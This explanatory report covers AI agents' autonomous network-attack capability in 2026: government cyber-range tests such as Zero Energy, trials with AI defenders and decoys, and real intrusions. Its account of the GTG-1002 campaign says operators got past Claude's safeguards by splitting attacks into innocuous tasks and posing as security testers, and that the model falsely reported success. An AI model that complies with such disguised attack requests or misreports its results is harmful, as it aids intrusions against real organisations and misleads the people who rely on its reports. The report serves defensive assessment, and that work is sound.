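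Fixed controls can still make a large difference. He and colleagues also list PACEbench, a 2025 benchmark that puts some targets behind a web application firewall, which filters out suspicious requests to a website. Every agent scored zero on those tasks. The models were older than those in the new Cochise tests, so the result may no longer hold. However, success on an open lab does not show that newer models can get past a firewall.

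*AgentCyberRange* (2026) criticises most earlier tests of what agents do after breaking in for using small networks or fixed attack paths. It makes an exception for The Last Ones, a simulated company network used in government tests. The paper's own benchmark combines attacks on web applications with movement through the network behind them, and software checks the results. Happe and Cito likewise concluded that the Game of Active Directory leaves little room to measure further progress. They suggested using networks with fewer vulnerabilities, several separate zones or active defenders.

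## Government tests on simulated company networks, 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used to test AI models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a single system to find a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, wrote that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and rarely simulated the monitoring that defenders use, so AISI began building its own cyber ranges.

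AISI planted a route in its first two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. It has since built a series of harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has no planted route, so an agent that solves it has found a route that the range's builders did not intend.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The agent starts with a foothold and must complete 32 steps, and nobody tries to stop it. AISI first estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours for the whole attack, and a later post gave 20 hours. In SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI credits SpecterOps, which also develops BloodHound, with expertise in designing and building both early ranges.

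AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 9.8 with the same budget.

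Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. The relationship was log-linear, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps, and AISI saw no sign of the gains levelling off. The person running the agent can get this improvement by spending more money, without any particular skill.

The lack of defenders probably explains part of this, since a longer run on a watched network would also give defenders more chances to notice the agent.

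The average number of steps completed overstates how close the agents came to finishing. The best run in the paper completed 22 of the 32 steps, but those 22 would take a human only about six of the 14 hours needed for all 32. The remaining ten steps would take a human an average of about 48 minutes each, compared with about 16 minutes for the completed ones.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later completed it in two of ten attempts, according to gentic.news. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has completed it once.

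A modest improvement in a model can turn occasional success in a long attack into frequent success, because small gains in reliability compound across the steps. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, an agent that finished three times in ten would succeed at each step about 96% of the time, and one that finished six times in ten about 98% of the time. These percentages are only illustrative, because the real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can often retry.

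### Cooling Tower and the May 2026 update

Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The best models in AISI's paper averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third.

In AISI's May 2026 update, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. It solved The Last Ones in six of ten, twice as often as the earlier version. The update also raises GPT-5.5's count of solves on The Last Ones from two to three.

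Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. A model with a 50% success rate would still succeed in three or fewer of ten attempts about one time in six, so part of the gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be luck. The first solves of Cooling Tower are firmer evidence of progress, because no model had completed it before.

AISI also tracks shorter tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in one program. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for the best models. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months.

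Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. They solved nearly all the longest tasks, which AISI estimates would take an expert 8 to 12 hours, so the tasks could no longer measure the models' limits. AISI said it was developing harder ranges and planned to add active defences.

### How Zero Energy was built

Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security authority, reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

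The network has three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate systems, management and research. A forest is a group of one or more domains with a shared directory. Accounts in one forest have no rights in another unless administrators create a link between them, so an intruder who takes over the corporate forest does not automatically control the research forest.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several other protections. Most of them address weaknesses that appear in earlier attack graphs:

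| Control | Weakness it is meant to remove |
|---|---|
| Dedicated workstation for privileged administration | Administrators log in to ordinary computers, where an intruder can capture their credentials |
| Signed or encrypted internal traffic | An intruder reads or alters messages as they cross the network |
| Single sign-on, which gives users one login for many systems | Users keep many separate passwords, and reuse or store them carelessly |
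| Endpoint protection | Malicious programs run unnoticed on a machine |

The rule in the first row would remove the kind of path described in Lambert's essay, where Bob administers a domain controller from a workstation that other people also control. In Ana's network, Ben's login on server R would break the same rule if his right to add members to the server team counted as a privilege.

The agents started on a machine with common security-testing tools. They could reach the network but had no account in any domain. They had to take administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain and prove it by recovering the password hash of the domain's built-in administrator account. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that Windows stores in place of the password itself. AISI gave the agents no guidance beyond this objective.

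### The results

AISI tested three OpenAI models. The success counts and medians are:

| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, within the 100 million that AISI had allowed on The Last Ones.

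Twelve successes out of twelve rule out a low success rate, though they do not prove that the model always succeeds. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have only about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. The result is also much more consistent than Mythos Preview's six in ten on the easier range.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are less conclusive. AISI noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Even so, the gap between the models is striking because tests of separate skills had shown a much smaller one. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), by the security company Irregular, reports an average success rate on individual network attack tasks of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws,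 the scores were 100% and 85%. When an attack requires many tasks in sequence, a difference of a few points on each can mean that one model always completes the attack and the other never does.

Some news coverage compared the five months people spent building the range with the five hours the model took to solve it. As Thesis9 points out, this compares building a test with passing it. It does not show how long human attackers would have needed.

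AISI had expected the range to last, but its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" it the first time AISI ran the test.

### How the models worked

Both Astra models formed hypotheses about how the network's services behaved, tested them with experiments, and combined what they learned on different systems. When they lacked a suitable tool, they built one or repaired a broken one. Zorz reports that the work drew on protocol analysis, operating system internals and cryptography. AISI had not seen models work this way on its earlier ranges.

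Older methods can only combine steps that somebody has described. On Zero Energy, the models worked out new techniques along the way, so a defender who had searched an attack graph of the same network might have found no path because nobody had written a rule for one of the steps.

The models also had to learn the network's layout by probing it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run amounted to more than 15 hours of experiments on a target whose only reactions came from automated protections.

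OpenAI rates both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its framework for managing dangerous capabilities. One criterion for that level is that a model can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. AISI said its results support the rating.

Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. It found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws across a range of targets but did not successfully attack fully hardened ones. The two findings are compatible if "hardened" covers different levels of protection, and Zero Energy had several weaknesses that a fully hardened network would not have.

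### Conditions that made the test easier or harder

The most important limit is that nobody responded to the attack. Endpoint protection ran automatically on the machines, but the range had no security staff or AI system to investigate alerts or disconnect a compromised machine. The test therefore measured whether the models could find and complete a path that fixed controls left open, not whether they could avoid detection, keep their access or cause harm on a live network.

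Irregular's results suggest that the newer model's advantage might be smaller against an active defence. In its tests of evasion, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. An agent that tries many experiments over 15 hours may also attract attention, though how much depends on what the experiments look like to a monitoring system. (Separate experiments with live defenders address this more directly.)

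AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that make a deployed model refuse or limit help with hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use. This seriously weakens any claim that an ordinary customer could repeat the attack, but not the result as a measure of skill, because a refusal does not show whether a model could have succeeded. In the earlier university test, for example, Claude Code scored nothing because it declined the task.

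Two technical conditions clearly favoured the attacker. First, AISI switched off a group of Windows protections called virtualization-based security because they did not work well on the range's virtual machines. The group includes Credential Guard, which isolates stored credentials so that even someone with full control of a machine cannot easily read them. It is meant to stop an attacker from using a compromised machine to take over the accounts that have used it, a step on which the identity snowball attack depends. Credential Guard does not protect the domain controllers' own password database, so it would not have guarded the final hash there, but it might have blocked earlier steps.

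The second was that the machines ran patches from before September 2026, while AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. The models could have used flaws that a fully updated network no longer had. Two months is a long delay at present, because software makers have issued patches at record rates since June (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Many real companies take longer than that to install updates, so the old patches make Zero Energy less hardened but not unrealistic.

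Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks, which could have helped or hindered the models, because a smaller network takes less time to explore but offers fewer openings. It runs entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services for logins and much else. It also has none of the forgotten systems that build up over the years, and no real users, so the models had nobody to deceive with a phishing email, which is the first step on the most likely path in the six-node network.

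The goal was also narrow. Recovering one hash shows that the models reached a position of control, but a real intruder would usually still have to find and copy the valuable data, or do whatever else they broke in to do.

AISI kept internet access off throughout. In separate security tests over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had acted against real outside systems.

Because of some of these conditions, the results understate what the models could do. AISI used no human guidance, and it expects that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling". That description is fair for this range, but the results do not show how the models would perform on a network with Credential Guard, current patches and a security team, each of which would make the task harder.

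### A route through the router

AISI intended the agents to start outside the company and break in through its externally visible machines. But the range's misconfigured router accepted connections from the agents' machine as if they came from inside the network, so the agents could reach protected internal services and domain controllers without first taking over an external machine.

The fault let the agents reach services on the internal machines but did not give them control of those services. The agents still had no login credentials, and the machines had their own protections. In MulVAL's terms, the fault added facts about which machines could connect to which, but no conclusions about who controlled them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the range, so the fault was not enough to make an attack easy.

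The router's fault could still have removed much of the work. In the fully repaired version of the six-node network, an intruder needs at least two unknown flaws to take over the domain controller C. If the firewall had a fault like the router's, the intruder could contact C directly from outside and would need only one. The effect on Zero Energy depends on how hard its external machines would have been to break into, which cannot be determined from this test.

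The test failed to measure how well models break into a company from outside. AISI says the models effectively began from assumed compromise, as if an intruder already had a foothold. The result is much better evidence about the second half of an attack, in which the intruder moves from a position inside the network to control of its most protected part. AISI plans to test the two halves separately in the next version of the range, with one starting point outside the network and another that includes a foothold.

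The fault also shows how an attack path can survive careful design. The network had an unintended route even though the builders had modelled the likely threats, SpecterOps specialises in attack paths, and outside experts had reviewed the security design. A design review checks how a network is supposed to behave, but a router can behave differently. CISA and the US Coast Guard had found the same problem at the infrastructure operator whose zones were separated only on paper.

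BloodHound would not have shown the fault, because it maps accounts and permissions and does not read router settings. A reachability checker might have, if it had an accurate model of the router and someone had run a query that allowed for an outsider forging a connection's source address. A query that treated every connection with an internal address as coming from inside the network would have reported the design as safe.

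AISI had a similar experience when it used AI models to test its own cloud platform, a system in real use. It found an unnoticed misconfiguration that allowed an intruder to impersonate other users. Neither case shows how common such oversights are. A range built in five months may contain more mistakes than a network that people have used and tested for years, although an older network has had more time to accumulate exceptions.

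An intruder can use an open route whether or not the owner meant to leave it open, so Zero Energy was a realistic test of the controls that were actually in place. The router fault makes it a weaker test of the controls its builders thought they had installed. AISI could test those more fairly by removing the fault and running the test again. Until it does, the result cannot show whether the models would have got past the external machines without the fault, or how much longer they would have needed.

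### The National Cyber Security Centre's reading

The NCSC responded the same day with a blog post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Haigh called the result a significant step up in cyber capability, but warned that it does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today.

According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks. It singled out those that do not meet Cyber Essentials or the Cyber Assessment Framework, two UK government-backed sets of security requirements. This judgement goes beyond the test, since Zero Energy contains no sample of real companies. It is still plausible, because many real networks lack protections that the models overcame on the range, and the models'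 cost of a few hundred dollars would deter few attackers.

The NCSC also thinks that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, will probably reach comparable cyber capability during 2027, because AISI reports that they trail the best models by four to six months. Safeguards would then offer less protection, since people who run a model on their own machines can often remove them. The NCSC says that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, and that organisations may need to reconsider risks they had accepted as manageable.

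Most of its advice concerns edges at the start of an attack path:

- disconnect systems from the internet if they do not need to be there, and put many of the others behind a login service or a private company connection
- patch the systems that remain exposed within hours instead of days, and monitor them continuously
- replace or remove old internet-facing systems that nobody can patch, scan or monitor, and assume until then that an intruder may already control them

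In the six-node network, the first two measures would target the unpatched web server (O→W) but would not affect the backup server's account on the domain controller (B→C), which both paths use. Further advice covers the rest of the network and includes passkeys, a form of login with no password to steal or reuse. Wider use of passkeys could remove the shared administrator password behind P→B if the machines support them.

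The NCSC acknowledges that none of these measures is new. It also asks organisations to keep tested backups and practise their response to an intrusion, which is useful even when an attack path remains open. The NCSC thinks attacks like those on Zero Energy would probably be detectable, but the range had nobody to act on an alert.

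## Fixed controls compared with defences that respond

On Zero Energy nobody acted on the alerts, so the models could keep experimenting until something worked. Defenders who respond can change the network while an intruder is still looking for a route through it. The few experiments that have tested this suggest that a response can stop an attack, but that much of what looks like response is hardening done just before the attack.

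### What a response changes in the graph

Suppose an intruder controls the staff computer P in the six-node network and has learned from the directory that one service account runs both the database and the backups. If the company replaces that account with two separate ones, the edge D→B disappears, but the intruder's map still shows a path that no longer exists. If staff change the shared administrator password, P→B disappears too. The intruder can read the directory again, but doing so gives defenders another chance to notice.

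Failed attempts also become costly. Suppose the intruder at P needs a new way to reach B and can keep thinking of ideas, each with a chance *p* of working. After each failure, defenders notice and remove the intruder with a chance *d*. The chance of ever reaching B is then:

*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*]

| Chance that each idea works | Nobody watching | Defenders notice 5% of failures | Defenders notice 20% of failures |
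|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

If no one monitors the network, a weak attacker with enough time and money gets as far as a strong one. Skill matters more when failed attempts risk detection. Strong attackers fail less often, so the same detection rate gives less protection against them.

Hardening a network half an hour before an attack also changes the graph, but the new controls are as fixed as the old ones when the intruder arrives. Several of the tests below gave the defender a head start, so their results combine the effects of hardening before the attack and responding during it.

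### The same networks with and without an AI defender

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on four networks, first alone and then against AI defenders. They report that the defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which developed alias2-mini, one of the two defending models. The others work for CYBER RANGES, which supplied two of the networks. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* uses the same figures to promote alias2-mini.

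The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender was either the same model or alias2-mini. On two of the networks, the attacker had an hour to capture flags, which are markers placed on target machines.

| Defence | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender, guarding one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate defender on every machine | 0 | 0 |
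| One defender with control of every machine | 0 | 0 |

Protecting one machine did little because attackers could get in the same way through others. The larger network had ten web servers with the same flaw, so protecting one left the other nine vulnerable.

The zeros on the larger network occurred because the defenders set every machine's firewall to drop traffic by default, which made all the servers unreachable, presumably for customers and staff as well. They did this before the attacker had gained a lasting foothold, so the result shows the effect of a drastic new fixed control more than that of a reaction. The test counted captured flags and did not measure whether the servers could still provide their services.

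The other two networks were commercial training ranges, one modelled on a technology company and one on a military intelligence exercise with two linked organisations. On these ranges, the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker.

| Range | Defender | Length of session | Machines taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | None | 5 h 4 min | 6 |
| Enterprise | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 |
| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 |
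| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 |
| Military | None, four sessions | 4 to 22 h | 3, 8, 3 and 16 |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 |

The upper figure of 55% comes from the enterprise range, where the attacker took six machines against the Opus defender and 11 without one. It excludes the weaker defences, including alias2-mini on the same range, which made no difference to the number of machines lost. It also uses the attacker's better result from two undefended sessions. In the other, the attacker took six machines, the same number as against the Opus defender, although crashing workstations had held it back.

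In the defended run with six machines, the attacker still took control of the domain. The defender had changed the domain's passwords, but the attacker found the new ones recorded on the monitoring system, where the defender had left the factory passwords in place. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues emphasise that the attack took three times as long. But they also report that the attacker stole the domain's password data about four and a half hours in, so most of the extra time came after the defender had lost the domain.

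The clearest successful response was on the military range. The Opus defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked its address 16 minutes later, and the attacker achieved nothing in the remaining six hours. But alias2-mini got the same result there without responding effectively. It put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of on the network's firewalls, watched the wrong zone and never noticed the attack. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute this result to the range's existing protections, such as strong passwords and limits on repeated logins.

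Run length may also have affected the results. With no defender present, the attacker needed three shorter sessions and then a 22-hour one to capture the whole military range. In the first session, which lasted about as long as the alias2-mini run, it captured only three machines. Each defender had only one run on each range, so the difference between three captured machines and none could easily be luck.

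### Twenty runs with imitated state hackers

In June 2026, largely the same researchers published *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), which reports a bigger set of runs on the two training ranges. They instructed Opus 4.6 to imitate five known hacking groups, including Russia's APT28 and North Korea's Lazarus Group. Each imitation attacked both ranges against both defending models. The defender again had a 30-minute head start, and each run lasted about six hours in total.

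| Range | Machines lost with the Opus defender | Machines lost with alias2-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 | 6, 10, 10, 11 and 12 |
| Military | 0 in all five runs | 0 in four runs, 2 in one |

Balassone and colleagues count all ten enterprise runs as compromises and all ten military runs as successful defences or stalemates, though two of the runs fit less neatly. They define a compromise as control of the domain or at least three machines, but they include an enterprise run in which the attacker took only two firewalls. They also count a military run in which two machines were lost as a defence, because the attacker broke through after the defender's session had ended.

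The results still differ far more between the ranges than between the defenders. Balassone and colleagues attribute this to the networks' design. The enterprise range had few internal barriers and many default passwords, so attackers who got into one machine quickly reached others. The military range had separate zones with gateways between them, which confined attackers to the outer zone even when they made tens of thousands of password guesses.

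Detection hardly affected who won. The fastest detection on either range took eight minutes, in an enterprise run where the attacker still compromised every machine. In one military run, the defender never detected the attacker but lost nothing.

The defenders did affect losses on the enterprise range, which averaged 4.6 machines with Opus defending and 9.8 with alias2-mini. Most of this gap came from passwords that Opus changed and alias2-mini did not. In the two runs with the smallest losses, the Opus defender had changed the domain's passwords before the attacker could use them. Factory passwords on security tools led to the most damage. In eight of the ten enterprise runs, the attacker used them to take over the defender's system for managing machines. Balassone and colleagues conclude that changing passwords beforehand mattered more than detection and response during the attack.

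The networks' fixed design explains more of the outcome than the defenders' reactions do, at least on these two ranges. It is less certain which part of the design mattered, because the ranges differ in their zones, passwords and login limits, and no run changed one of these alone. Every run also had a defender, so the experiments can't show how much the defenders contributed on either range. Balassone and colleagues argue that longer runs would have ended the same way because the attackers had run out of routes. That is doubtful for the military range, where the earlier attacker, which faced no defender, had needed much longer to succeed.

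### Fixed rules and automatic response in endpoint protection

In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) tested Microsoft's endpoint protection on an eight-machine variant of the Game of Active Directory. The protection combines fixed rules with an automatic response. The researchers used NodeZero, an automated penetration tester, as the attacker. Their employer, Horizon3.ai, sells NodeZero and benefits from evidence that customers need to test their settings.

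In each round, an AI agent chose fixed rules for the endpoint protection, and NodeZero then attacked the network. One agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other used a smaller security model from Cisco. Both could choose from 26 policies, within a budget that limited changes per round. They usually settled on the same three. Microsoft's automatic response, which can cut off a suspicious account or isolate a machine, stayed on throughout.

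The rules chosen by the agents accounted for 1.8% of recorded blocks with Claude and 0.7% with the Cisco model. Microsoft's automatic response made the rest. The rules' true share is probably higher, because Microsoft records repeated rule events from the same process only once per hour. A rule against password theft fired mostly on harmless Windows activity, so some of the rule blocks were false alarms.

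A block count doesn't show whether an attack reached its goal, and the study does not compare success with and without the automatic response. The early trials are better evidence of how strong that response was. Accumulated alerts from previous attacks made the product treat the machines as high-risk. It then cut off accounts and isolated machines so early that several penetration tests in a row produced almost no data. Prinos and Brush had to clear the alerts and release the machines between runs.

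An intruder can build on earlier attacks against fixed controls, but against the responsive defence here, earlier attacks made later ones harder. The defence's response was also difficult to predict. Two tests of the same network, run two days apart with no fixed rules deployed, produced 111 and 991 automatic blocks.

### Decoys and professional testers

A decoy is a fake machine, account or file that no legitimate user needs, so any contact with it is suspicious. It adds false nodes and edges to the intruder's map of the network. A decoy is a fixed control unless a person or program responds to its alerts.

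In *The Tularosa Study*, Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues describe their experiment, the largest controlled test with human attackers. More than 130 professional testers each attacked their own copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. Some copies also contained 50 decoys, which answered scans like real machines but could not be broken into. The researchers told some participants, both with and without decoys, that there might be deception on the network.

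Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the results of 123 participants:

| Group | Participants | Average successful exploits reported | Average alerts for the most common exploit on real machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, not told | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, told | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, not told | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
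| Decoys, told | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Decoys slowed the testers down. In the decoy groups, over half of the commands that named a particular machine were aimed at a decoy. Every participant in those groups set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine, so a defender who was watching would have been warned in time.

Knowing about possible deception did not help participants get around it. Those who were told touched their first decoy sooner, perhaps because they went looking for the deception. They took about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 for those who were not told. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person, who wrote that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot," also mistook real machines for fakes.

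Only 11 of the participants who were warned about deception tried to log in to a decoy, against 22 of those who were not. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues take this as a sign that the warned participants made less progress, but some may have been more careful instead. Without decoys, the warning had no statistically significant effect on performance, although some participants blamed deception that wasn't there.

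The testers had only one day and a general warning, and they faced no consequences if caught. An intruder with a list of the decoys would be in a very different position. *The Moonraker Study*, an earlier experiment by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, also found that deception on the machines themselves kept participants from completing a data theft.

### Decoys that trigger a response

Singer, Saquib and colleagues (2025), in *Perry*, come closest to isolating the effect of response. They ran scripted attackers on five networks of 20 to 50 machines, with three versions of the defence. The first had no decoys, and the second had ten decoy machines and 50 decoy passwords. The third added detailed monitoring to the same decoys, so that the defence could detect contact with a decoy and restore the affected machines to a clean state. The table gives the average share of its goals that one of these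 attackers, which tried every route it could find, achieved over three runs.

| Network | No decoys | Decoys only | Decoys with response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelled on the Equifax breach | 100% | 86% | 3% |
| Modelled on the Colonial Pipeline breach | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Office building | 66% | 66% | 6% |
| Every machine vulnerable | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| Each machine holds a password for another | 100% | 100% | 0% |

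Decoys alone mostly slowed this attacker down, because it could eventually try everything. Trying everything became a poor strategy once contact with a decoy had consequences.

Few other tests keep the network the same and change only the response. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared networks with and without a defender, but usually in single runs, and their defenders also hardened the network. Balassone and colleagues always had a defender, and Prinos and Brush always left the automatic response on. The Tularosa study changed only the decoys and what participants knew, and nobody acted on the alerts. None of these experiments used an attacker as capable as the models that solved Zero Energy.

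Perry's tests also show that knowing a network's layout helps an attacker only while that knowledge is accurate. On the Equifax-style network, decoys without a response delayed an ordinary attacker by 49%, but delayed one that already knew the layout by only 2.5%. That attacker went straight for the real data and touched decoys only after stealing it, too late for an alert to prevent the theft. On the pipeline network, the researchers slowed the same kind of attacker by about 55% by leaking it a false layout.

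There is less evidence on language-model attackers. Singer and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which stole data in two of ten runs without decoys and in none of the ten runs against each of three decoy defences. Two successes are too few to show much of a drop. Stronger evidence is that the model directed about 90% of its commands at decoys, though it was much weaker than current models.

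*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested decoys separately from ordinary repairs. A small language model tried to steal records from a mock web service that leaked a working password-like key. It succeeded in all 20 runs with the leak open and in none of 20 after Ghifiardi closed it. Replacing the leaked key with a decoy also gave zero successes in 20 runs, so the decoy prevented no more thefts than the repair. However, the decoy let the service identify the attacker and cut it off in 19 of those 20 runs.

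The decoy's position mattered. In two earlier runs, a somewhat larger model ignored decoys placed beside the real leak, took the key and exported the records. Other work gives mixed evidence on whether agents avoid traps they suspect. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognised, while *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites attack agents that skip suspected decoys.

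An automatic response can also block a legitimate user or the defender itself. In one of Ghifiardi's later trials, an AI agent doing legitimate work had a valid key but used the decoy key, and the service cut it off. In the enterprise run of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the alias2-mini defender changed its own login settings after four hours, locked itself out and could do nothing for the rest of the attack.

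## What intruders have done outside tests

Human intruders have searched attack graphs of real companies for years, and since 2025 investigators have documented break-ins carried out mostly by language-model agents. The published cases contain little sign of the new techniques that models worked out on Zero Energy, most likely because the intruders seldom needed any.

### BloodHound in criminal and state hands

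MITRE, which maintains the ATT&CK catalogue, lists six groups and one campaign that have used BloodHound. Wizard Spider, TA505 and Play are criminal groups linked to ransomware, which encrypts a victim's data so that the attackers can demand payment. APT29 and Ember Bear work for Russian intelligence services. Researchers suspect that Chimera and the people who ran the campaign, Operation Wocao, are based in China.

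Intruders run BloodHound after they have a foothold. MITRE matches its functions to 11 entries in its catalogue. Eight cover discovery inside a network, such as finding which accounts are domain administrators and who has logged in where. The other three concern running the collector and compressing its results. Ember Bear used BloodHound to profile Active Directory networks. The intruders in Operation Wocao used it to find trusts, the links through which one domain accepts another's accounts.

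The effect is harder to establish. On a page last updated in 2023, the security company Red Canary ranked BloodHound among its top ten threats and called it a common precursor to ransomware or further testing. The ranking counts authorised tests as well as attacks, so it overstates criminal use. Neither source traces the path a group took after its search, or shows that the group would have failed without the search. Professional testers found such paths by hand before BloodHound existed, so a skilled group could probably have found them too, though more slowly.

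### The campaign that Anthropic disclosed

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

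The group built a scaffold that split each intrusion into small tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Most of these tasks looked like ordinary security work when viewed alone. The operators also told the model that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences.

| Stage | What the model did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
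| Scouting | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Whether to move on to an attack |
| Breaking in | Found flaws, then wrote and tested exploits | Whether to use an exploit |
| Lateral movement | Collected credentials and worked out what each one opened | Whether to use them, especially on sensitive systems |
| Stealing data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | What to take and keep |

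Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours on a break-in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the exploit. The percentage is a poor measure of who was in charge, because the person made the decision to attack in those few minutes.

Lateral movement is the stage most similar to the search methods in earlier sections. The model tried stolen credentials on internal systems and mapped what each account could access. This map amounts to an attack graph built by probing, much like the one Incalmo computes as it learns about a network.

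Anthropic confirmed only a "handful" of successful intrusions. Strong defences, mistakes by the model and the bans Anthropic imposed over the following ten days could each explain some of the failures. The report doesn't separate these possible causes, so the ratio of successes to targets doesn't measure how well those organisations were protected.

The model also falsely claimed success, reporting credentials that did not work and presenting publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which slowed the campaign, according to Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*. The review of 111 studies found the same fault in tests.

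This obstacle has probably shrunk since then, at least for goals that software can check, because a false claim would not have counted as a success on Zero Energy.

Few of the people Anthropic has caught misusing its models used them to find routes through a network. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop malware or other attack tools, but only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement. Attacks on Active Directory were also rare. One possible reason is that BloodHound already finds attack paths through Active Directory for free, and does not make up false ones as a language model can.

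GTG-1002 used 30 techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue. The median account used 16, and several accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as low-risk used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out for its scaffold, which linked the stages of an attack and let the model choose the next stage. Most of the group's tools were free penetration testing programs.

### From a public web service to the cloud in under ten hours

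Unit 42 is the research and incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. On September 2, 2026, it described an intrusion in which agents carried out the individual steps for a human attacker. According to Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, the attack took less than ten hours and needed no previously unknown flaw:

1. The attacker broke in through a public web service, and an agent mapped the services inside the network.
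2. Other agents searched the company's code and found passwords and access tokens written into it.
3. The tokens gave access to the system that stores the company's other credentials, including those of its top administrators.
4. The attacker misused the company's automated software-building system to obtain keys to its cloud accounts.
5. With those keys, the attacker used the company's own AI services for further work, at the company's expense.

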